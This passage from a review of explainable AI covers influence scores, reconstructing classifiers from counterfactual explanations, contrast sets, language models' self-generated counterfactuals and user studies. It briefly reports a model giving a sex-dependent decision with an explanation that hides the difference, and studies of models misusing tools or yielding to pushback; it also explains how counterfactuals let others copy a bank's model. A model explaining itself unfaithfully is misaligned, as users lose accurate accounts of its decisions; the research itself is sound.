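In *Under the Influence*, Johannes Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find examples that are known to matter. They trained one language model on the full dataset and a second on what was left after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as containing "himself" or a similar word. They then looked at cases that only the first model got right. For example, the first model might give "The boy hurt himself" a higher probability than "The boy hurt herself", while the second does not. Each case is a two-way classification, with the boundary where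 the two sentences are equally probable.

For each case, they scored about 5 million training sentences by subtracting each one's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. For a model trained on 5.6 billion words and word fragments, the table gives the percentage of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the removed property. TrackStar estimates curvature from the shortened gradients themselves.

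| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantities after "there are" ("there are few cars") | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Word order in questions ("which girls ran?") | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on all four. *Under the Influence* describes gradient similarity as consistently the weakest, but gradient similarity beat TrackStar on questions. Facts, such as which city is a country's capital, were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both things the fact connected, such as the city and its country, and TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC.

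The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and does not use the model. It scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best influence method on questions, and did worse on everything else. A keyword search was bound to find the reflexive sentences, because Sindlinger and colleagues had identified them by their words and the two test sentences differed only in one of those words. Still, K-FAC's 30% on reflexives shows that influence scores can miss a property that a method needing far less computation finds.

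A top-ranked sentence without the property isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Many were still related to the test sentence, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". In a separate study of 15 kinds of grammar, William Dai and colleagues found that removing the most influential indirectly related sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The test by Sindlinger and colleagues therefore measures whether top-ranked examples share a chosen property, which is narrower than whether they affect the output.

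For reflexives and words like "anymore", the method worked much less well when it used only the correct sentence. Asking why the model chose "himself" instead of "herself" gave better examples than asking only why it chose "himself". Someone tracing a classifier's decision should therefore name the alternative class, as in a counterfactual explanation.

The models had at most 356 million parameters, and the researchers trained each one only once, so larger models or other random seeds could give different percentages. The results support using influence scores to choose which records to investigate. To test whether those records explain a refusal, a bank should remove them together, retrain with several random seeds, and compare how often the old and new classifiers refuse the applicant.

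## How accurately the examples locate the boundary

Tracing a refusal to influential training examples shows what shaped the decision boundary, but not where it lies. A valid counterfactual shows that the boundary passes somewhere between the original input and the counterfactual. If the boundary is smooth, the closest counterfactual also shows its orientation at that point, so a few of these can reveal much of an unpublished classifier.

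### A right angle at the nearest point

*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) proves that the line from a refused applicant to the closest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. The argument uses a ball centred on the applicant and just large enough to reach the counterfactual. No part of the boundary lies inside the ball, because it would be closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. The boundary therefore touches the ball at the counterfactual without entering it. The two surfaces must have the same tangent plane at that point, since a difference in slope would make them cross. The ball's tangent plane is at right angles to its radius, which is the line from the applicant to the counterfactual.

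In the loan example, the applicant is at (3, 2) and the closest counterfactual is (3.96, 3.28). The difference is (0.96, 1.28), which points in the same direction as (3, 4). The boundary is perpendicular to that direction and passes through the counterfactual, so its equation is 3*a* + 4*b* = 3 × 3.96 + 4 × 3.28 = 25. The bank's decision for every possible applicant can therefore be worked out from this one counterfactual, but the scores can't, because 3*a* + 4*b* − 25 and 6*a* + 8*b* − 50 have the same boundary.

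The right angle depends on the bank using straight-line distance. If the bank instead minimises the sum of the changes, it returns (3, 4), and an auditor who assumed a right angle would draw the boundary at savings of £40,000 and conclude that income is irrelevant. Rounding the closest counterfactual to the nearest £1,000 causes a smaller error. The auditor then gets the line 10*a* + 13*b* = 82.9, on which an applicant with no income needs savings of about £63,800 rather than the true £62,500.

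Organisations usually explain refusals but not approvals. Someone who sends random inputs to a linear classifier therefore learns its boundary only after a refusal. The chance of a refusal within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ, where *v* is the share of possible inputs that the classifier refuses. If *v* is 0.3, five attempts produce a refusal 83% of the time. If the organisation explained approvals too, one attempt would always reveal the boundary.

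### Curved boundaries

On a curved boundary, a tangent plane is accurate only near its own counterfactual, so the auditor needs many planes. If the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved points stays inside it, the whole region lies on one side of every tangent plane. The space enclosed by the planes is then never smaller than the region itself. For a circle of radius 1, four evenly spaced tangents form a square whose area is 0.86 too large. The excess falls to 0.17 with eight tangents and 0.04 with sixteen.

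Dissanayake and Dutta prove how fast the error shrinks when the counterfactuals come from random queries. With *d* features and a large number *n* of counterfactuals, the expected error is proportional to:

n^(−2/(d−1))

The error is the share of inputs on which the reconstruction and the original classifier disagree. Doubling the number of counterfactuals cuts the error to a quarter with 2 features, much as for the circle, and to a half with 3. With 21 features, the error scales as the number of counterfactuals to the power −0.1, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as many counterfactuals. For a digit image of 784 pixels, halving it would take about 10¹¹⁸ times as many.

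The theorem assumes the approved region is convex with a smoothly curving boundary, and that every counterfactual is the closest one in straight-line distance. It also assumes the queries are random and independent, and that the inputs used to measure the error are spread evenly over the full range of every feature. Few trained classifiers have convex approved regions, and an even spread includes many applicants who couldn't exist. The slow rate comes from curvature in many directions, since a linear classifier with 21 features needs only one counterfactual. In simulations with spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than the theorem predicts.

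A ReLU network's boundary is usually neither smooth nor convex, but it consists of flat pieces, and one closest counterfactual is enough to recover the piece it lies on. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into cells small enough that the boundary is flat within nearly all of them. The chance that *n* random queries recover every piece is then at least:

1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

Here *k* is the number of cells that the boundary crosses. Each of these cells contains the closest counterfactuals for some share of the input space, and *v* is the smallest such share. If *k* is 100 and *v* is 0.01, the formula gives at least a 34% chance with 500 queries and at least a 99.6% chance with 1,000. The paper gives no way to work out *k* and *v* for a real network, and even finding the closest counterfactual for such a network is NP-hard.

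### Reconstruction from imperfect counterfactuals

Practical search methods rarely return the closest counterfactual, so experimenters train a copy of the classifier instead of drawing planes. The original boundary runs right beside the counterfactuals. If the copy is trained on them as ordinary approved cases, it tends to leave a margin between them and its own boundary, and so approves people whom the original refuses. Dissanayake and Dutta avoid this with counterfactual clamping, which penalises the copy only if it scores a counterfactual below the threshold.

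They tested it with 400 queries on census, bail and two credit datasets. The copies agreed with the original neural network on 94% to 99% of test records, compared with 89% to 92% for the obvious method. Copies with an extra layer did almost as well. The type of counterfactual mattered little, except for C-CHVAE, which searches a generative model's latent space. With 200 queries on one of the credit datasets, its agreement was 82%, compared with 95% or 96% for five other search methods.

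Dissanayake and Dutta found that classifiers were easier to copy when their output changed more slowly as the input changed. Adversarial training tends to slow such changes, so a more robust classifier may also be easier to copy, but the study varied only an ordinary penalty on large weights and did not test adversarial training.

Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, study an auditor with less information, who has a fixed set of past decisions with counterfactuals for the refusals and can't ask for more. They point out that many classifiers with different boundaries can fit such data equally well, so no method can identify the right boundary. They also found that common search methods often return counterfactuals well inside the approved region. An auditor who treats these as boundary points will systematically place the boundary too far into that region.

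RECAST therefore builds a prototype for each class instead of trying to recover the boundary. Each prototype is a cloud of points that blends the class's own cases with the counterfactuals, and never gives the counterfactuals more weight than those cases. The blend minimises the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much movement it takes to turn one cloud into another. RECAST then gives each new input the class of the nearer prototype. The table shows the percentage fidelity of copies of neural networks, with 100 decisions of each kind.

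| Data | Counterfactuals as ordinary approvals | Clamping | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 80.1 | 84.3 | 90.8 |
| Bail | 41.5 | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| Home-equity credit | 42.7 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| House prices | 45.9 | 71.6 | 71.2 |

On three datasets, the obvious method agreed with the original classifier less than half the time. RECAST did best on every dataset except house prices, where clamping did equally well. Its advantage shrinks as the number of past decisions grows, and eventually ordinary training without counterfactuals does just as well.

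Fidelity can also overstate how well a copy reproduces the original's boundary, because most inputs lie far from the boundary and are easy to get right. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked separately at inputs to which the original assigned a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. When they added noise to the inputs, the copies' fidelity dropped, and RECAST's lead over the other methods was larger among these borderline inputs than overall.

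### Auditing and copying

By reconstructing a closed classifier, a regulator could check it for discrimination without its owner's cooperation. Applicants could pool their explanations to estimate their chances before applying, which is useful because credit-card applications can lower a credit score. But a competitor could also copy a model that was expensive to build, and a fraudster could search a copy for adversarial examples without alerting the bank.

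For auditing, it is important that the copy treats groups of people as the original does. Zhao and colleagues compared the scores of different groups under each copy and under the original, and RECAST reproduced the original's disparities most closely. Even so, if a copy agrees with the original on 91% of people, most of the disagreements could still be in one small group. An auditor with any access to the original classifier should use the copy to find suspicious cases and then check them on the original.

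A model's owner can make copying harder by limiting queries or giving less exact counterfactuals, but both also hinder auditors. A bank with a linear rule can't avoid this conflict if it gives every refused applicant the exact closest counterfactual. Counterfactuals that change a single feature reveal less, since each gives one point on the boundary and no direction. Two such points determine the boundary when there are two features, but 21 are needed when there are 21 features.

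### Contrast sets for text

Sentences have no obvious straight-line distance between them and no tangent planes, so researchers who test text classifiers often choose the nearby examples by hand. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the experts who build a test also edit its items slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. For example, "Two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs are face to face" is true of one pair of photographs, and changing "two" to "three" makes it false.

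Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are both built to change the classifier's output. Experts write a contrast set by editing inputs to change the correct answer, without consulting any classifier, so their edits mark where the boundary should be. The test is whether the classifier's output changes too.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took about a working week. The table gives four of the results as percentages. A model is consistent on a set if it gets every item right.

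| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Sentences about pairs of photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Attaching phrases in English grammar | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited items were not simply harder. Consistency is harder to interpret, because larger sets offer more chances to fail. Film reviews have one edit per set, so independent errors would give a consistency of 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, almost exactly the observed figure.

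The grammar result is more revealing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The program scored 95.7% on a standard test of grammar, but in pairs like this it nearly always attached the phrase to the same word in both sentences. It evidently relied on the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase itself.

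Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". When a model fails on an item, this proves that its boundary is in the wrong place nearby, but a success doesn't prove that the boundary is right, since nobody can test every nearby sentence. The models they tested date from 2020 or earlier, and far stronger ones have replaced them.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) applies the idea to newer language models. It recommends making small edits to programming problems, such as swapping a unit or changing "all" to "some", a permanent part of testing, and grading the answer on the edited problem. Other researchers have tried to check edits automatically. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models judged 529 edits that crowd workers had made to the opinions of food or service in reviews. Of the edits that the models accepted, 94% were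 correct according to human labels, compared with 83% of all the edits they judged. But the models also rejected half of the correct edits, and those may not be typical of correct edits in general.

### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

If a language model classifies cases described in words, a user can ask it what change to a case would have changed its answer. This requires no search and no access to the model's parameters. The user can then give the model the changed case in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes.

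Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested minimality as well as validity. They built three datasets of 1,600 to 1,936 cases, each containing every possible combination of values for a few features. The tasks were to predict whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. They asked a model to classify every case, which gave them its complete decision boundary and let them look up the closest counterfactual to any case.

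One study tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. When asked only for a counterfactual, the models gave answers that were nearly all valid but much farther from the original input than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was valid every time, yet it overshot the closest counterfactual by 16% of the dataset's full span on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the dataset (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46% of the time, which reveals almost nothing about where the boundary lies.

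When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The valid answers were very close to the boundary, and o3 overshot it by only 1% or 2%. Across all models and datasets, the share of answers that exactly matched a closest counterfactual rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. For Llama 3.3 on house prices, the pattern persisted under three other distance measures and twenty rewordings of each prompt.

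Mayne and colleagues then looked for the cause of the invalid answers. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3, 91% of its invalid answers stayed invalid under every wording, which suggests that few were valid answers that failed by chance because of an unstable boundary. Difficulty measuring distance could explain some of the weaker models' failures, but not those of o3, which picked the nearest of four options correctly in all 1,000 trials.

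The most likely cause is that the models didn't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of the larger DeepSeek model's written reasoning and found no attempt to predict them. The reasoning often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Training does little to develop this skill, because it never rewards a model for correctly predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

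Newer models have replaced all seven, so the percentages describe systems of early 2025. The datasets also have at most four features. Mayne and colleagues expect richer data to be harder. That is plausible for the same models, but we can't infer from it how later ones would do.

### Harder tasks, larger models and newer tests

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models, which have since been superseded, on six datasets. Most models usually produced valid counterfactuals for film reviews, where changing a few adjectives is enough. On school mathematics problems, which they had to edit so that their answer became a given number, validity ranged from 0% to 13%. In one case, Llama had to change the answer from 16 to 25. It changed a weight of 2 pounds to 3, which made the correct answer 22, and then gave 26 when asked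 to solve the new problem.

The test has to take place in a new conversation. When the earlier exchange was left in the context, the medium-sized Mistral model's validity on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%, but the model may have just repeated the target number from that exchange. A user who asks "are you sure?" in the same chat could therefore get a reassuring answer that means little.

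Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but the larger member of a family had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons in the paper's main results. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which were already old by then, and found a much clearer effect of size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama's edits changed its answer 4% of the time, and the largest Llama's did so 89% of the time. Across the experiments, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. Asking the model to name the decisive words first usually produced smaller edits but didn't reliably make them more valid. The study couldn't measure how far the edits overshot, because nobody can list every possible film review.

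*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on newer models, though not on minimal counterfactuals. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have also replaced. Each model classified a case and explained its answer in ordinary prose. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it avoided active intervention, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

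Although the explanations carry some information about nearby cases, a model can't necessarily forecast its own behaviour in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or misuse a tool. The forecasts had a correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The most advanced models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge.

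In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models improved on kinds of prompt they hadn't seen in training. The researchers obtained the correct answers by making each edit and running the model again. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. These measurements support a counterfactual explanation of the error without relying on anything Gemma said about itself.

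*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle by letting a model send the changed case to a fresh copy of itself, so the model gets the actual decision on that case instead of guessing it.

An answer that overshoots the boundary is also useful if the model can be run again. Suppose a language model applies the bank's rule and replies that £100,000 of income and £100,000 of savings would have been enough. The boundary must cross the line between that point and the applicant's position. A program can test the midpoint, keep the half in which the decision changes, and repeat. The crossing it finds is at about (4.06, 3.21), only slightly further from the applicant than the closest counterfactual, because the line happens to run almost straight towards the boundary. Ten runs of the model locate the crossing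 to within about £80 of income and savings.

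## Whether such examples help people predict a classifier

A refused applicant usually sees one counterfactual, whereas a program can learn a classifier's boundary from hundreds. To measure how much people learn from examples, researchers ask them to predict the classifier's output. In forward simulation, people see explanations for some cases and then predict the output on new ones. For example, they might predict whether the bank would lend to someone with an income of £50,000 and savings of £25,000 (it would, with a score of exactly 0). In counterfactual simulation, they predict the effect of a change to a known case, such as whether the applicant at (3, 2) would have got the loan on an income of £50,000 (they would not, as the score would be −2). A control group sees the same cases without explanations, because people can also learn from the cases themselves or guess from common sense.

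Researchers have to hide the classifier's output during the test, because otherwise people could read off the answer, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out. Some also take the explanations away, which tests what people remember and can change the result. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people who had learned from written rules predicted better with the rules in front of them than without.

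Many studies ask people for their opinions of explanations instead of testing whether they can predict the model's output. For example, participants in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) rated how understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying counterfactuals were. Such ratings are a poor substitute for a prediction test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer altered questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

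### Four studies of counterfactuals

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 people on an invented app that predicts from five facts whether someone is over the drink-driving limit. Participants first guessed the app's answer for 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also read a counterfactual, for instance that John would have been under the limit on 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another read a causal statement, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then guessed the app's answers for 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. The table gives accuracy over both phases and the total scores on two questionnaires.

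| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals led to more correct answers than no explanation did, but the gain was fewer than four answers out of 80, though it is unlikely to be chance. Counterfactuals were not reliably better than causal statements for prediction, although people found counterfactuals much more satisfying.

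*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and smaller study, found no benefit for prediction. It asked 45 healthy people to imagine that they had diabetes and were getting advice on insulin doses from a computer. One group read rules stating where the advice would change, such as a temperature threshold. Another saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had been right. After 18 such cases, participants predicted the advice in 30 new ones. Neither group did significantly better than the control group. The rules helped people identify which factor had decided the advice, but the examples didn't. People's ratings of their own understanding were almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (−0.007). With about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Warren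 and colleagues found.

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) reports the most favourable result. Players in a game chose how many leaves of five plants to feed to a pack of aliens, and a decision tree determined how the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, one group also saw, for each of its last two choices, a counterfactual diet that would have worked better. In the harder version, with 39 players, nobody in the control group had more than the minimum of two aliens after 12 rounds, while packs grew in the group shown counterfactuals. Players shown counterfactuals also did better in a simpler version with 43 players.

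Players could do well by copying the suggested diets, so the size of the pack partly measures whether they copied them. A question at the end of the game is better evidence of understanding. In the harder version, players who had seen counterfactuals correctly identified 3.0 relevant plants on average, by the study's scoring, compared with 1.9 in the control group. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports another experiment with the same game, in which people learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from ones chosen to be plausible. That favours minimality, at least where people don't know what a plausible input looks like.

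Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested 236 people with a model that predicts house prices, which are numbers rather than classes. Each group saw either no explanation, scores for each feature, an ordinary counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature. When participants saw the model's prediction and had to estimate the true price, only the interval group did significantly better than the group with no explanation. When they had to predict the model's output, no group did better than any other. Röber and colleagues call intervals superior, but they found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so the study doesn't establish that interval counterfactuals are better than ordinary ones.

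### Showing people training examples

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, had people classify photographs with the help of an AI system. Showing people heat maps of the important pixels helped no more than showing them the nearest training examples. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heat maps did worse than the AI alone. The experiment measured how well a person and a classifier work together, and a person can work well with a classifier without being able to predict it.

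In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) showed 160 people photographs and asked them to predict which of two classes an image classifier had chosen. Some participants also saw four example images, two from each class, while others saw heat maps, both the examples and the heat maps, or neither. The photographs included "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered images that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

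Without explanations, people mostly expected the classifier to be right. According to the fitted statistical model, a typical participant predicted 97% of the classifier's correct answers but only 26% of its errors on the adversarial images. With examples, participants predicted more of the errors (35%) but fewer of the correct answers (88%). With heat maps, they predicted 49% of the errors. If a classifier were right about four in five ordinary photographs, examples would reduce people's overall accuracy from about 83% to 77%. The examples were also chosen to point towards the classifier's answer and stayed on the screen during the test, so the gain on errors doesn't show that people had learned how the classifier works.

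Showing people similar cases can also lead them to judge a classifier's errors as more correct, as *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) found in two experiments with 349 people.

All three studies chose examples for their similarity or teaching value, not for their influence on training. There is much less evidence about influential examples as this report defines them, because the volunteers who tried AIDE only said whether its explanations had helped.

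### Adversarial examples as explanations

No controlled study appears to have shown people adversarial examples as explanations and then tested how well they predict the classifier. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) proposes using adversarial examples as explanations. In its prototype interface, people judge whether an altered image still shows the same thing, but their answers are used to retrain the network.

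In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had people make the adversarial examples themselves. Participants edited hotel reviews to mislead a classifier that detects fake ones, which is a demanding test of whether they knew what the classifier responded to. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, explanations of individual predictions didn't help participants reduce its confidence, but they were helped by a general list of word weights taken from a linear model trained to imitate the classifier.

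### How rarely anyone checks

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, which proposed 100 different methods. Only 36 papers (31%) reported a user study. Of these, 25 tested the paper's own method and 7 compared methods. Later papers often cite a figure of 21%, which is those 25 as a share of all 117. Many of the studies also had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics.

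It is unclear how much this has changed. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) notes that more well-designed studies had begun to appear. However, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) still calls them surprisingly scarce and relies on the 2021 count. Nobody seems to have repeated that count for counterfactuals.

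In a broader review, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because they looked for user studies only in papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation". An earlier survey they cite found user tests in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. But even if the 2025 search missed nine out of ten user studies, the share would be only 7%.

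### One example and many features

One possible reason for the weak results is that people can infer little about a boundary from a single example. An applicant who is told only that savings of £40,000 would have been enough may conclude that income doesn't matter, and would then wrongly predict that the person with £50,000 of income and £25,000 of savings would be refused. With more features, more rules fit the same example, and even a program needs a great many counterfactuals to reconstruct a curved boundary in many dimensions.

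Most participants who received explanations in a study by van der Waa and colleagues said afterwards that they had found them difficult to apply to new situations. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, people learned more when the same changes explained a whole group of cases. Similarly, in the hotel review study, a general description helped where explanations of single predictions did not.

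In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people which attributes of invented animals, such as colour or leg position, an image classifier relied on. One group saw series of counterfactual images, and another saw a plain grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's output. The two groups did about equally well overall, although counterfactuals made some attributes easier to identify. Comparing counterfactuals with a grid is a harder test than comparing them with no explanation, and a fairer one, because a grid of ordinary inputs requires no special method.

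Having too few examples can't be the whole problem, however. Warren and colleagues' participants saw 40 counterfactuals and gained less than five percentage points, and Röber and colleagues' intervals, which each covered a range of values, didn't make the model easier to predict.

### Mistaking a counterfactual for a cause

The other suggested reason is that people read a counterfactual as a claim about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactuals for nine factors, for instance that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant or rented a penthouse.

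In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend such changes as a way of raising Tom's salary than those who saw only the system's prediction. They did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary, so the counterfactuals had changed their views about causes in particular. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers, but it recurred in a second experiment with 271 people. In that experiment, a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causal, brought the recommendations back down to the level of people who had seen no counterfactuals.

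This is good evidence that the misreading happens, but it doesn't explain why people predict classifiers badly. Somebody who believes that office plants raise salaries will correctly predict that this system assigns higher salaries to people with office plants. The opposite mistake, assuming that a classifier relies on whatever really matters, would harm predictions more. Folke and colleagues' control group did roughly this when its members expected the classifier to recognize what people see.

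### Whether recourse requires understanding

A defender of counterfactuals can reply that recourse requires only a correct recommendation. The refused applicant can save another £20,000 and get the loan without knowing anything about the line 3*a* + 4*b* = 25. This seems right for someone who will do exactly what the explanation recommends, and in that case a poor score in a prediction test is no objection to the counterfactual.

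The reply is weaker when people do something slightly different from what they were advised. Suppose the applicant saves only £38,000 in total but gets a small pay rise. An income of £33,000 is now enough for the loan and £32,000 is not, but the applicant can't tell this from the original advice. The nearest counterfactual may also not be the one a person would choose to follow. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the nearest counterfactual matched their preference in only 64% of cases.

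The causal misreading also matters, depending on what the person wants. A loan applicant wants the bank's approval and gets it by making a change that flips the classifier's output. Tom wants a higher salary, but renting a penthouse would raise only his predicted salary and would cost him money.

People who have to decide when to overrule a classifier need to know when it is likely to be wrong. In a second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 other people advice that was correct only two-thirds of the time. Those who also received rules or examples followed the advice more often than the control group, even when it was wrong, and did not make significantly better decisions.
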